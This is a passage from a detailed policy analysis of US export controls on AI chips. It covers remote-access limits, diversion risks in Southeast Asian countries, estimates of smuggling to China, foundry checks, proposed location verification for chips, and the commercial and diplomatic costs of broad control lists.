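A customer could also divide its work among several providers. The limit covers linked data centres together, but if several unconnected companies each rent out less than the limit, none of them needs a licence or can see the customer's total. Splitting the work causes little difficulty when the customer is running models, since each site can answer its own requests. It is a real handicap when training a single large model, though Prime Intellect's experiments suggest that the handicap is shrinking. The rule is thus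 better at stopping a Chinese company from leasing one very large cluster than at capping its total rentals. To cap the total, BIS would have to collect and combine customer records from competing companies worldwide.

A similar problem can arise within one data centre if it has many Chinese customers, each well below the limit. Whether their use is counted together matters a great deal to an ordinary cloud company, and Morrison Foerster says companies should comment in particular on the threshold and how use is added up. It also suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the computing that serves Chinese-owned customers from the rest.

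### Five more countries

The end-use rule depends on what suppliers know, and they may be deceived. BIS therefore also required a licence for all shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which it considers to have "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The Secretary of Commerce can add other countries after consulting either the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. In the same rule, BIS formally rescinded most of the Diffusion Rule, restored the 2023 country list that the Diffusion Rule had replaced, and tightened the checks that chip factories must make.

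BIS has kept part of the Diffusion Rule. Morrison Foerster note that it still claims authority over foreign-made advanced chips, wherever they are going. The licence requirement is back to covering only a list of countries, but BIS can extend that list again without first widening its claim of authority.

The five-country requirement does not apply to chips for companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States, provided that the exporter files reports, which are monthly according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). Amazon can therefore equip a data centre in Singapore without a licence, while a Singaporean competitor has to apply for one. *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* (Garekar, 2026) calls this a two-tier environment. Amazon still has to observe the limit on renting to Chinese companies, because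 the exclusion covers only the country requirement.

The security argument for the exclusion is that American prosecutors can reach an American parent company much more easily than a foreign one, and that the American parent has more to lose. But the exclusion also gives American cloud companies an advantage over local rivals. A government that wanted only to prevent diversion could have offered the same terms to any company that accepted the same reporting and inspections.

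### The argument over the rule

BIS calls the remote-access control "a logical extension of existing controls", which is hard to dispute for Blackwell chips. If a Chinese company may not buy a chip in any country but may rent thousands of them in a neighbouring one, the ban on sales mainly affects where the data centre is built. The rental trade was also large. Garekar reports that companies such as Singapore's Megaspeed had bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips for data centres across South-east Asia, and that such centres could lawfully serve Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent until the rule came out.

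From the American point of view, renting computing power to Chinese companies has one advantage over selling them chips. A provider can cut off a customer, but nobody can recall a chip that is already in China. A complete ban on renting would remove that control and give Chinese companies another reason to buy from Huawei. Case-by-case review allows BIS to approve rentals it can monitor, but BIS has not yet shown how often it will approve them.

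The burden is first on data centres. Garekar expects every data centre in Singapore to have to audit its clients' direct and indirect ownership, in case one is a shell company with a Chinese parent. Even an operator with no Chinese customers has to do this, because it can't otherwise know that it has none. BIS could have spared small operators most of this work, because a data centre with fewer than 758 H100s and no links to other data centres cannot exceed the limit, whoever its customers are. A supplier can check this from the size of the order and the site.

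The choice of countries is harder to assess. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) objects that BIS published no evidence for each country and did not show how much of the problem it could have solved by enforcing the old rules better. Singapore and Malaysia are plausible choices, given their role in the electronics trade and their existing data centres. The public case for Brazil is much weaker. Secrecy may be justified if the evidence comes from intelligence, but it prevents a listed country from knowing what it would have to change to get off the list.

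Enforcement depends on foreign governments, because American officials can't walk into a data centre in Jakarta to see who is using it. BIS says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and might respond with import restrictions, further licence requirements or a lower status under its rules. Cooperation has not been smooth so far. According to Garekar, Singapore's home affairs ministry complained that the US Justice Department and the FBI had done little to help its investigations despite repeated requests.

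Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, notes that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the 132-page rule without prior notice or comment. Comments are open until 19 January 2027, two months after the rule took effect. BIS announced that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan they had never seen a BIS rule that BIS had not written. BIS staff will have to interpret the text and answer exporters' questions about it, though outside authorship doesn't make a rule wrong.

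Singapore responded within hours. In a joint statement quoted in Xinhua's *Singapore studies impact of new U.S. chip export controls* (2026), two ministries said they were studying the details and talking to affected companies and American officials. *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’* (Ang, 2026) reports that the government also defended the country's standing as a "trusted international business hub" and said it did not condone companies using their links with Singapore to break other countries' laws. The government made no public threat to retaliate. Its digital minister, Josephine Teo, who was in San Francisco that week, sought "trusted access" for legitimate businesses (Ng, 2026, *S’pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking ‘trusted access’ for legitimate businesses*).

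CNA's *Singapore, US agree to follow up on arrangements* (2026) reported that by 18 November the two governments had agreed to follow up on arrangements for continued access. If these lead to quick licences for Singaporean companies, the country requirement will mostly serve to record who is buying. That would burden the companies less than refusals would, and might give BIS as much information.

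## Smuggling, factory checks and location checks

Controls on subsidiaries and rented computing work only if someone knows who owns a chip and where it is. With smuggled chips, the US government may know neither. Most of these chips were already on the control list, so listing more models would not stop the smuggling. Controls can instead extend to other stages of a chip's life. BIS has added them at the factory, and members of Congress want to add them after the sale by requiring location checks on exported chips.

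### How many chips have reached China

Nobody can count smuggled chips directly. The most detailed estimate, Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), puts the total at the equivalent of 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That is about 466,000 physical chips, because many were faster than an H100. The central estimate is about a third of all the AI computing power in China. It is also three times what China got from legal imports of the H20 before April 2025, measured by 8-bit arithmetic, which undervalues the H20 for running models.

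The researchers estimated the total in two ways and averaged the results. First, they added up alleged cases of diversion from indictments and press investigations, which came to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. They reduced this figure to allow for false allegations and chips that never arrived, then scaled it up to allow for undetected smuggling, which gave about 530,000.

The estimate depends most on the share of smuggling assumed to come to light. The researchers put this at about 25 per cent, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, but allowed for anything from 10 to 80 per cent. Their central figures imply that about 130,000 H100-equivalents from the known cases actually reached China. The total would be about 160,000 if that is 80 per cent of all smuggling, and 1.3 million if it is 10 per cent.

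The other method starts from dealers inside China, where selling these chips is legal and journalists can interview the sellers. The researchers multiplied the number of dealers by the chips each one sells in a year, then added a share for buyers who don't use dealers. This gave about 700,000 chips, but the inputs were very uncertain. For 2024, they used a range of 38 to 150 dealers, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year.

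CNAS (2025) had earlier put the 2024 figure at around 140,000 chips, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Epoch AI's figure for the same year is 169,000. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025. These estimates are not fully independent, which makes their agreement weaker evidence. The ChinaTalk estimate starts from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI borrowed its dealer method from CNAS.

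Customs records are a more independent check. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. The $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents at the prices Epoch AI uses for its largest smuggling case. But not every server contains AI chips, and two countries' customs figures often differ even for legitimate trade.

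Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), at the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, give a much higher figure in *No Red Flags*. They say that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. An H100 uses about 1.25 kilowatts, including its share of the server's power, so 1.5 gigawatts would run 1.2 million H100s. That is within Epoch AI's range, although the SemiAnalysis figure may include another year of smuggling.

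Smuggling grew from about 159,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025, when roughly half the smuggled chips were Blackwells. Epoch AI attributes part of the growth to the controls. The Financial Times found that smugglers moved more than $1 billion of AI chips into China in about three months after the government restricted the H20 in April 2025. Some buyers seem to have turned to more powerful smuggled chips when they could no longer buy the H20 legally.

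### Super Micro and Megaspeed

Two cases make up almost 90 per cent of the computing on Epoch AI's list, and no court has ruled on either.

In March 2026 federal prosecutors in New York charged three men, including a co-founder of the American server maker Super Micro, with conspiring to send servers containing Nvidia chips to China. They allege that $2.5 billion of servers went to a pass-through company. Epoch AI notes that the indictment explicitly describes only $510 million of these as reaching China, in April and May 2025, but also says that "most" of the pass-through company's orders under the scheme went there.

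Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, gives another reason to doubt that the servers stayed where the seller sent them, which is the electricity they need. The buyer was reportedly a firm in Bangkok. Running that many servers would take more than 100 megawatts, and all the data centres in Thailand together have only a few hundred.

Megaspeed, the Singaporean company that rented Nvidia chips to Alibaba and others, is a harder case to judge. It reportedly imported at least 136,000 chips, worth $4.6 billion, between 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia audited the company in late 2025 at the US government's request and found about 86,000 of them. Nvidia later said it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all the chips, but did not say how many were in those warehouses. Nvidia had also told officials that it visited eight data-centre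 operators, two of which said they did not have Megaspeed's servers. Megaspeed categorically denies smuggling. The first audit established only that Nvidia could not find about 50,000 chips at the time, and Nvidia has a stake in the findings because it sold the chips.

On 8 December 2026 prosecutors connected the two cases. They alleged that a new defendant had conspired with two of the men from the Super Micro case to divert servers, partly on behalf of Megaspeed and its customers (U.S. Department of Justice, *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology*, 2026). AP's *Chinese CEO working on behalf of Megaspeed diverted Nvidia AI chips* (2026) describes the new defendant as a Chinese electronics executive. Gooding's *Jensen Huang Faces Two New Bombshells as Nvidia Scrutiny Grows* (2026) quotes the US attorney as saying that some of Megaspeed's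 customers had ties to the Chinese military. If these allegations are true, Epoch AI may have counted some servers twice, because in April it treated Megaspeed and the pass-through company as separate.

| Case | H100-equivalents on Epoch AI's list | Basis for the figure | Status in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Super Micro | 141,000 | Indictment | Charges pending |
| Megaspeed | 111,000 | Press reports of Nvidia's first audit | Company denies smuggling; prosecutors allege diversion on its behalf |
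| Aperia, a Singaporean cloud company | 10,000 | Allegations | Chief executive has pleaded not guilty |
| Hao Global | 1,776 | Plea deal | Admitted |

The admitted case is less than 1 per cent of the list. It surely understates the scale of smuggling, since prosecutions take years and prosecutors can reach only some of the people involved. But a government that cites hundreds of thousands of smuggled chips as a reason for new rules is relying on a model and on charges it has yet to prove.

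### What a factory has to presume

A Chinese company that cannot buy an Nvidia chip can also design its own and try to have it made abroad. Most chip designers, including Nvidia, have their chips made by a contract factory, or foundry, such as Taiwan's TSMC. The foundry has to work out from the design and the customer's answers whether the finished chip will fall under 3A090, and it can get this wrong. In 2024, analysts took apart a Huawei AI processor and found a die made by TSMC, which American rules had barred from supplying Huawei since 2020.

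In October 2023 BIS told foundries to treat a design as a "red flag" if it had more than 50 billion transistors and would share a package with high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, explain that a red flag obliges a company to make inquiries. The H100, with 80 billion transistors and HBM, fits the description. But the L40S has 76 billion transistors and the L4 has 36 billion, and both use ordinary graphics memory. Both need a full licence for China, and a foundry could have made either without encountering the red flag.

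BIS began controlling high-bandwidth memory (HBM) itself in December 2024. Chinese companies that could make a usable AI processor still needed HBM, and three companies (SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States) made nearly all of it. The limit on bandwidth density, 2 gigabytes a second per square millimetre of package, is well placed because hardly any product comes near it from either side. Each stack of HBM in an H100 moves about 670 gigabytes a second from roughly 110 square millimetres, a density of about 6. A memory chip in an RTX 4090 moves 84 gigabytes a second from about 170 square millimetres, a density of 0.5. This gap, which doesn't exist between AI and gaming processors, let BIS control the memory in AI chips without affecting the memory in gaming cards.

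In January 2025 BIS replaced a warning sign with a presumption, which reverses the burden of proof when a chip's purpose is unknown. Under the 2023 approach, a foundry asked by a start-up to make a 7-nanometre chip for car cameras could make and ship it unless something looked wrong. Now the foundry has to treat the chip as it would an H100 until there is a recognised reason not to.

The designer's own word is not enough to clear a chip. The January 2025 rule allowed three ways of doing it:

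- The designer is one that BIS has approved by name, or one that counts as authorised, broadly because it is based in Taiwan or a partner country and has no Chinese parent.
- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside China, and confirms that the finished package contains fewer than 30 billion transistors.
- A packaging company that BIS has approved confirms the same thing.

For packages without HBM, the limit rises to 35 billion transistors in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029. BIS therefore allowed for some progress in ordinary chips, though only about 7 per cent a year. It made no such allowance in the TPP limit of 4,800. Most phone processors have well below 30 billion transistors, but Apple's M3 Max, a laptop chip from 2023, has 92 billion, so a foundry can clear a chip like it only based on who designed it.

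Morrison Foerster reports that in November 2026 BIS narrowed the ways foundries and packaging companies can clear chips from designers that are neither approved nor authorised. The routes it narrowed depend on where the designer is located or where its ultimate parent is headquartered, which in effect adds a version of the headquarters test to the factory check. A foundry may now be able to clear a small camera chip from a French start-up but not an identical chip from a French subsidiary of a Chinese company.

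The presumption is broad, but it protects the original control. Without an effective check at the foundry, a Chinese company could order the equivalent of a chip it is barred from buying. BIS has also assigned the checks to foundries and packaging companies, which are few and already handle the designs. The presumption mainly burdens new designers. An established company probably has approval already, while a start-up has to get it or find a supplier willing to vouch for its chip. Foundries also have to send BIS quarterly reports on some of their customers, which gives them a reason to prefer customers that need no report.

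### What a location check can establish

The Chip Security Act is meant to address genuine Nvidia servers that leave the factory lawfully and then disappear, a problem that foundry checks cannot help with. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version unanimously in March 2026. Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, proposed adding a revised text to the annual defence bill. Under this text, the Secretary of Commerce would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for exported chips, meaning a reliable way to verify whether anyone has illegally diverted them.

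| Method named in the bill | What it can establish | Main limits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| On-site audit or inventory | That particular chips are in a particular building that day | Costly and intrusive; inspectors need a record of what should be there |
| Periodic attestation | That a company in continuous control of the chips says they are all accounted for | Depends on the company's honesty and records |
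| Timed signals | That a particular chip is within a certain distance of a known server | Works only when the chip is installed, switched on and connected |

The Secretary could also accept other methods that show "with significant confidence" that a chip has not gone to a forbidden destination.

Timed signals, often called pings, can limit how far away a chip could be, because no signal travels faster than light. A trusted "landmark" server sends the chip a challenge, and the chip answers using a secret key that identifies it. Each millisecond of the round trip allows for at most about 100 kilometres between them through optical fibre, or 150 kilometres at the full speed of light. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip in Shenzhen would need at least 17 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore. If the answer arrives in 2 milliseconds, the chip is within 300 kilometres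 of the server and cannot be in China.

A slow answer is much weaker evidence of location, because the signal may have met congestion or taken a long route. Landmark servers therefore have to be near where chips are supposed to be, and the result is only as trustworthy as the chip's key and the servers. CSET puts the best achievable accuracy at about 20 miles (32 kilometres), according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to tell Malaysia from China, but not always Singapore from Johor Bahru, the Malaysian city just across the water, and it cannot show that a chip is in the building named on a licence.

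The method is cheap. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates that the firmware would cost less than $1 million to write and the servers between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year to run. They also point out that the method cannot detect a diversion while chips are in transit or storage. BIS would learn of such a diversion only when the chips failed to come online.

A chip's failure to respond to a location check can be useful evidence, provided that ordinary faults are rare. One American supercomputing centre replaced about 0.45 per cent of its A100s and H100s each year. At that rate, a company with 136,000 chips, the number Megaspeed bought, would replace about 600 a year, so faults could not explain why 50,000 had stopped responding.

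CSET researchers assessed whether five kinds of check were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), by one of the researchers, reports that only physical inspections and pings met all four criteria. In the more than 10 million scenarios the researchers then simulated, inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings did. They still see serious limits in pings and would keep inspections for following up suspicious cases. Inspections can fail too. In the Super Micro indictment, prosecutors allege that the defendants deceived inspectors about what was in a facility.

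The two groups of researchers disagree about a simpler idea, asking an owner at short notice to send in a few chips chosen by serial number. Avellar and Grunewald rate it as highly effective, while CSET's researchers think mail-in checks are not secure enough, presumably because an owner might send a substitute. Small samples are good at catching large diversions, which matter most, provided substitution can be prevented. If 50,000 of 136,000 chips had really gone missing, requests for ten random serial numbers would have had a 99 per cent chance of including at least one missing chip. If only 1 per cent had gone missing, BIS would need about 300 requests for a 95 per cent chance. BIS first needs a register of which chips should be where.

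### How the duty takes its reach from 3A090

The bill applies to products that BIS classifies under 3A090, 4A090 and related entries, and sets no performance limits of its own. Any mistake in those entries therefore carries over to the location duty, and if BIS lowered the TPP limit, the duty would cover more products without another vote in Congress. The drafters have tried to address this with exceptions. The July 2025 draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), left most of these to the Secretary, while the June 2026 text puts them in the definition.

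| | July 2025 draft | June 2026 text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Base list | 3A090, 4A090, two related entries and similar items | 3A090, 4A090, related entries that include encryption products, and similar items |
| Gaming cards and other products not meant for data centres | Secretary may remove products not marketed for AI data centres | Excluded if neither designed nor marketed for data centres |
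| Ordinary processors (CPUs) | No separate exclusion | Excluded |
| Network switch chips | No separate exclusion | Excluded |
| Who may attest | US-headquartered companies and their subsidiaries | Also others the Secretary considers reliable |

The change affects cards like the RTX 4090, which is in 3A090 because of its speed. The 2025 draft would have treated it as a covered product until the Secretary removed it, while the 2026 text excludes it from the start. The same is true of Intel's fastest Xeons, which appear to have crossed the 4,800 limit by accident. A buyer who gathers thousands of gaming cards would escape the location duty, but extending the duty to those cards would mean tracking them in people's homes.

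The 2026 text is stricter in one respect. The 2025 text left out products that their makers did not market for AI data centres. The 2026 definition also depends on a product's design, so a company could not take a data-centre chip out of the bill just by changing how it marketed the chip.

The bill's drafters overlooked high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is listed as 3A090.c. BIS expressly excluded HBM from its November 2026 rule on remote access, but the bill's definition does not exclude it, even though a stack of memory cannot respond to a location check.

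The bill also covers more destinations than 3A090. BIS generally requires no licence to send an H100 to a British company in London, but the bill covers exports to any foreign country. The Secretary could set different requirements for different regions and companies, and might require very little for exports to London. The duty would apply to chips already abroad only if somebody re-exported them or transferred them within a country, and it would not apply to chips that stay in the United States.

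### The dispute over feasibility, security and privacy

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who co-sponsored the bill, said that Nvidia's representatives reacted in technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this", though they never put anything in writing. His account appears in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review. Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request to confirm it. Foster is describing private conversations from one side, and he wants the bill to pass.

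Nvidia's own products are better evidence. In December 2025 it announced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor their chips and can indicate which country they are in. In late November 2026 Voltgrid News reported that Nvidia would require location verification from cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in AI chips, and that the tool covered 100,000 chips, though Nvidia gave no start date. An earlier test had already shown that a basic version of the method works on H100s. These make it hard to argue that pings are infeasible. It is fairer to object that they are untested, because monitoring customers who want to be monitored is much easier than catching someone who is trying to hide. The tool's reported coverage is also limited, since Megaspeed alone bought more than 100,000 chips.

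Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* raises a different objection, that location means little without context. A GPU in Singapore might serve an American company or an intermediary with ties to China. This is correct, and a ping can't show who is renting a chip. That is a reason not to rely on location checks for the rule on remote access, but they could still help find chips that have left Singapore. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* quotes Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, who says that BIS has no reliable way to know where chips end up after the first export. Even a rough signal would help its investigators decide where to look.

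One security concern is that attackers could exploit any channel a chip uses to communicate with its maker. Such channels could also reduce trust in the chips. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in the H20 and cited American proposals for tracking chips. Huizenga's text largely meets these objections. It does not direct the Secretary to require a feature that disables a chip outside its permitted area, a kill switch, physical changes to hardware, or anything that would "meaningfully undermine" a chip's cybersecurity.

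These concessions weaken the bill. A chip diverted to Shenzhen will keep working, and software is generally easier to tamper with than a dedicated circuit. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* raises the question of whether embedded technical controls can substitute for institutional enforcement. The controls in this version of the bill could not, because they would only have to detect diversion, and prosecutors and BIS would still have to act on it.

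The CAIS Action Fund, an American advocacy group that supports the bill, says that pings protect privacy and do not enable government surveillance. That is a reasonable description of a ping, which reveals a rough location and nothing about the work a chip is doing. It is less convincing as a description of the bill, because Huizenga's text would also let the Secretary keep a record of the location and current user of every covered chip abroad, and require anyone involved in selling or guarding the chips to supply that information. A foreign cloud company might well object more to the record than to the pings.

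### A shorter list or a better-enforced one

Supporters argue that location checks would let BIS approve more exports safely, because it could verify where the chips are. The CAIS Action Fund says BIS must currently choose between broad restrictions, which push buyers towards Chinese chips, and generous exports, which smugglers exploit.

This is a good argument when applied to the list of countries. BIS added Malaysia, Thailand and three other countries in November 2026 because it thought chips were likely to leave them. If daily checks could confirm that most chips in Malaysia were still there, requiring a licence for each shipment would add less protection. But the bill only calls for the Secretary to report any recommendations for more flexibility over countries, and does not oblige BIS to relax anything.

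The argument does not apply to the list of chips. A chip that BIS removes from 3A090 also drops out of the location duty, unless the Secretary finds it similar enough to a listed one. An official willing to let a mid-range data-centre chip go anywhere except China, provided BIS could see where it went, would therefore have a reason to keep it listed. Easy location checks also weaken a common argument for a short list, that officials cannot keep track of a long one. If a server can check a million chips almost as easily as 100,000, enforcement costs will do less to restrain BIS from listing more chips.

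The data-centre exclusion stops the duty from spreading to gaming cards and office processors as they get faster, but it doesn't limit the duty within data centres. Whether verification shortens any list therefore depends on whether the government commits to this in advance, for example by promising to drop the licence requirement for a country once its data centres have passed checks for a set period. Without such a commitment, exporters would probably have to satisfy both the licence rules and the location checks.

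## What a broad list costs

Cheap location checks would make a long control list easier to enforce, but the list would still have other drawbacks. American sellers lose customers, and Chinese buyers put their money into domestic chips. Foreign firms look for parts that don't need an American licence, other governments retaliate, and licensing staff have more applications to read. Some of these drawbacks grow with every item added to the list, while others would be nearly as serious with a short list.

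### Lost sales and research money

A chip company pays for a design once and then sells copies of it at a high margin, so profits from China help pay for the next design. If a rule closes that market, the company has less to spend on research. Nvidia's annual reports show what happened to its revenue from China, including Hong Kong:

| Financial year, ending in January | Revenue from China | Share of Nvidia's revenue |
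| --- | --- | --- |
| 2022 | $7.1 billion | 26% |
| 2023 | $5.8 billion | 21% |
| 2024 | $10.3 billion | 17% |
| 2025 | $17.1 billion | 13% |

Nvidia's sales to China almost tripled in the two years after the first controls, though they shrank as a share of its total sales. Its sharpest loss came in April 2025, when the US began requiring a licence to export the H20 chip to China. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold chips and purchase commitments, missed another $2.5 billion in sales that quarter, and expected to lose about $8 billion in sales the next quarter.

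By late 2026, sales to China hardly affected Nvidia's results. According to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed data-centre chips there in the quarter that ended on 25 October, and then stopped shipping them. Nvidia reported total revenue of $115.8 billion for the same quarter, up 103 per cent from a year earlier. The licensed sales were about 2 per cent of that revenue and less than a twentieth of the year's growth.

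This is good evidence for the usual reply to complaints about lost sales, that chips in short supply go to other buyers. Nvidia's research spending rose from $7.3 billion to $12.9 billion between its 2023 and 2025 financial years. But the reply applies to factory capacity, which Nvidia can use for other products, not to finished chips designed for China. Nvidia wrote off H20s because it had no other market for them. The reply is also weaker for products that are not scarce. A company such as Intel that loses Chinese orders for ordinary server processors may have no other customers waiting to buy them.

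The best study of American suppliers in general suggests that they do not easily replace lost customers. *Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, covers 732 Chinese companies and institutions that BIS had put on the Entity List or one of two similar lists. It uses a database of business relationships to identify their American suppliers, and compares these suppliers with other American firms of similar size in the same industry and period.

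When BIS listed a customer, the supplier's share price fell 2.5 per cent more than otherwise expected. The average supplier lost $857 million in market value, and suppliers together lost $130 billion. Their revenue, profits and employment also fell relative to similar firms, and banks lent to them on tighter terms. In the three years after a listing, suppliers did not form new relationships with customers at home or in friendly countries to replace those they had lost. Crosignani, Han and Macchiavelli, in *Navigating Geoeconomic Risk*, found that the losses spread to mutual funds holding the suppliers' shares, and that fund managers responded by selling shares in exporters to China.

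The $130 billion is investors' immediate judgement of future profits, not a count of lost sales. The study also measures the effect of listing particular customers, mostly before BIS began to control AI chips by performance, so nobody can use it to work out the cost of lowering a TPP limit. The suppliers' capital spending did not fall significantly, which is evidence against the claim that controls deprive companies of investment. The researchers take this to mean that firms made short-term cuts, such as to staff, but kept their long-term plans.

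### Faster Chinese substitution

A Chinese company that can buy Nvidia chips has little reason to rewrite its programs for Huawei's. Once it can't, its orders and its engineers' time go to Huawei's chips, which improve as more people use them. Crosignani and colleagues found this pattern among the companies that BIS listed. The listed companies formed new relationships with Chinese suppliers, and also bought more from foreign suppliers that the American rules did not cover.

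Beijing has been pushing in the same direction. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that China's internet regulator had told large technology companies to stop buying an Nvidia chip made for the Chinese market. A year later the restrictions extended to the H200, a much better chip. Reuters reported in November 2026 that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports, although several big internet companies had each obtained about 10,000. At $25,000 a chip, the $2.4 billion in sales amounts to 96,000 chips, which is closer to the number those companies obtained than to the number in Hong Kong. Nvidia therefore either sold most of the stored chips in other quarters or had not yet counted them as sold.

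Huawei, the largest of China's AI chip makers, cannot easily fill a gap of that size. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that the company planned to make about 600,000 910C processors in 2026, roughly twice as many as in 2025. A 910C has a TPP of about 12,500, or four-fifths of an H200's. If both reports are right, the chips in Hong Kong have more computing power than a full year's planned output of Huawei's main AI chip. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations calculated in December 2025 that Huawei would produce about 5 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2025 and 2 per cent as much in 2027.

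Supporters of the controls reply that China would pursue self-sufficiency whatever the United States did. China set up a national chip investment fund in 2014, eight years before the first chip controls, and in 2026 it turned away chips that Washington was willing to let it buy. The refusal is weaker evidence than it looks, because by then China had seen the American government cut off the H20 within a week, and a buyer with that experience may well prefer a worse chip from a domestic supplier.

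The better reply is that Huawei is limited by manufacturing, not demand. The most advanced chip factories depend on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print very fine patterns on silicon. Only the Dutch company ASML makes them, and it cannot sell them to China. Chinese factories have to print the same layer several times with older machines, which is slower and spoils more chips, and more orders cannot quickly change that. This argument depends on other countries' controls, however, and BIS's *Annual Report to Congress* for 2025 names chipmaking equipment as the area where the lack of alignment with partners is a particular concern.

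Only the most advanced chips on a broad list are hard for China to replace. Chinese factories can already make reasonable server processors and mid-range graphics chips with older machines. If BIS restricts exports of those products, Chinese buyers can turn to domestic makers, who gain customers as a result.

### Customers who design out American parts

Foreign manufacturers can also escape American controls by not using American components. Commercial satellites are the standard example. After an inquiry into help that two American companies had given China with failed rocket launches, Congress moved commercial satellites to the munitions list from March 1999. A satellite maker then needed the same kind of State Department licence as a weapons maker to export a television satellite or its parts, or even to discuss technical details with a foreign customer.

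American satellite makers lost market share afterwards. Ryan Zelnio, writing in The Space Review in 2006, put their average share of the commercial market at 83 per cent before the change and 50 per cent after it. The Aerospace Industries Association, a trade body, has cited figures showing that the American share of satellite exports fell from 73 per cent in 1995 to 25 per cent in 2005. The European manufacturer now called Thales Alenia Space advertised satellites without parts subject to American export controls, which China could launch on its own cheap rockets.

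People disagree about how much of this the rule caused. The telecoms boom ended soon after 1999 and orders collapsed. European manufacturers were merging into stronger companies at the same time. Customers ordered only a couple of dozen large commercial satellites in a typical year, so two or three contracts could move the market share by ten points. The export figures also start four years before the rule, so they include any decline that was already under way.

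In a 2007 survey by BIS and the Air Force Research Laboratory, which gives a more direct measure, companies attributed about $2.35 billion of lost foreign sales to the controls from 2003 to 2006, or nearly $600 million a year. That is a serious loss, though the companies had an interest in reporting a high figure. Foreign satellite makers also didn't avoid controlled American parts completely. In 2013 an American electronics company, Aeroflex, paid a penalty over unlicensed exports of parts, some of which had gone into satellites supposedly free of such parts. Congress allowed the president to move satellites off the munitions list that year, and most commercial ones came off in 2014.

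American licensing is harder to avoid with AI chips than with satellites. BIS claims authority over chips made in practically every advanced factory outside China, and no European company is comparable to Nvidia. A customer in Brazil that wants to avoid American licensing altogether has to buy a Chinese chip, accept lower performance and adapt its software. The satellite case applies better to the less advanced products on a broad list, which other suppliers also sell.

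The wider technology industry shows some signs of avoiding American export controls. CSIS's *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process* describes a survey of 31 American exporters between January and March 2026, about two-thirds of them in the chip industry. Several said that customers were looking for suppliers outside the American licensing system, and 20 per cent were restructuring their business to avoid certain control categories. 88 per cent said that foreign competitors made comparable products, but the question covered everything the companies sold, so the result does not show that a foreign competitor makes a chip comparable to the H200. CSIS recruited the companies through industry associations, and warns that those with bad experiences may have been keener to answer.

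### Allies and retaliation

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 caused the widest offence among partner countries. On the day of its release, two senior members of the European Commission objected that it restricted only some EU countries, and said that selling chips to the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. BIS now says in its annual report that the rule would have "alienated American partners and allies". This is a new administration's judgment of its predecessor's work, but the three-tier system did aggrieve dozens of friendly governments in order to deal with a problem that mainly concerned a few transit countries.

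The clearest case of retaliation followed the September 2025 rule that extended Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed firms. Days later China announced broad controls on rare-earth magnets, which are used in motors, electronics and weapons, and cited the American rule as part of its justification. TTNews' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*, a Bloomberg story, reports that career staff had warned the head of BIS that the rule would be hard to implement, though a person familiar with the agency denies that they did. The two presidents agreed to a truce in October, and BIS suspended the rule.

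Nexperia, a Dutch company that makes simple chips for cars, was caught in the same dispute. Its Chinese owner was on the Entity List, so the new rule applied to Nexperia too. The day after BIS issued the rule, the Dutch government took control of the company, citing problems with its management. China then blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese plants, and carmakers in several countries warned that they might have to stop production. Although none of this involved an AI chip, it shows how far the effects of an ownership-based control can spread, because a listed parent may own companies that nobody considered when listing it.

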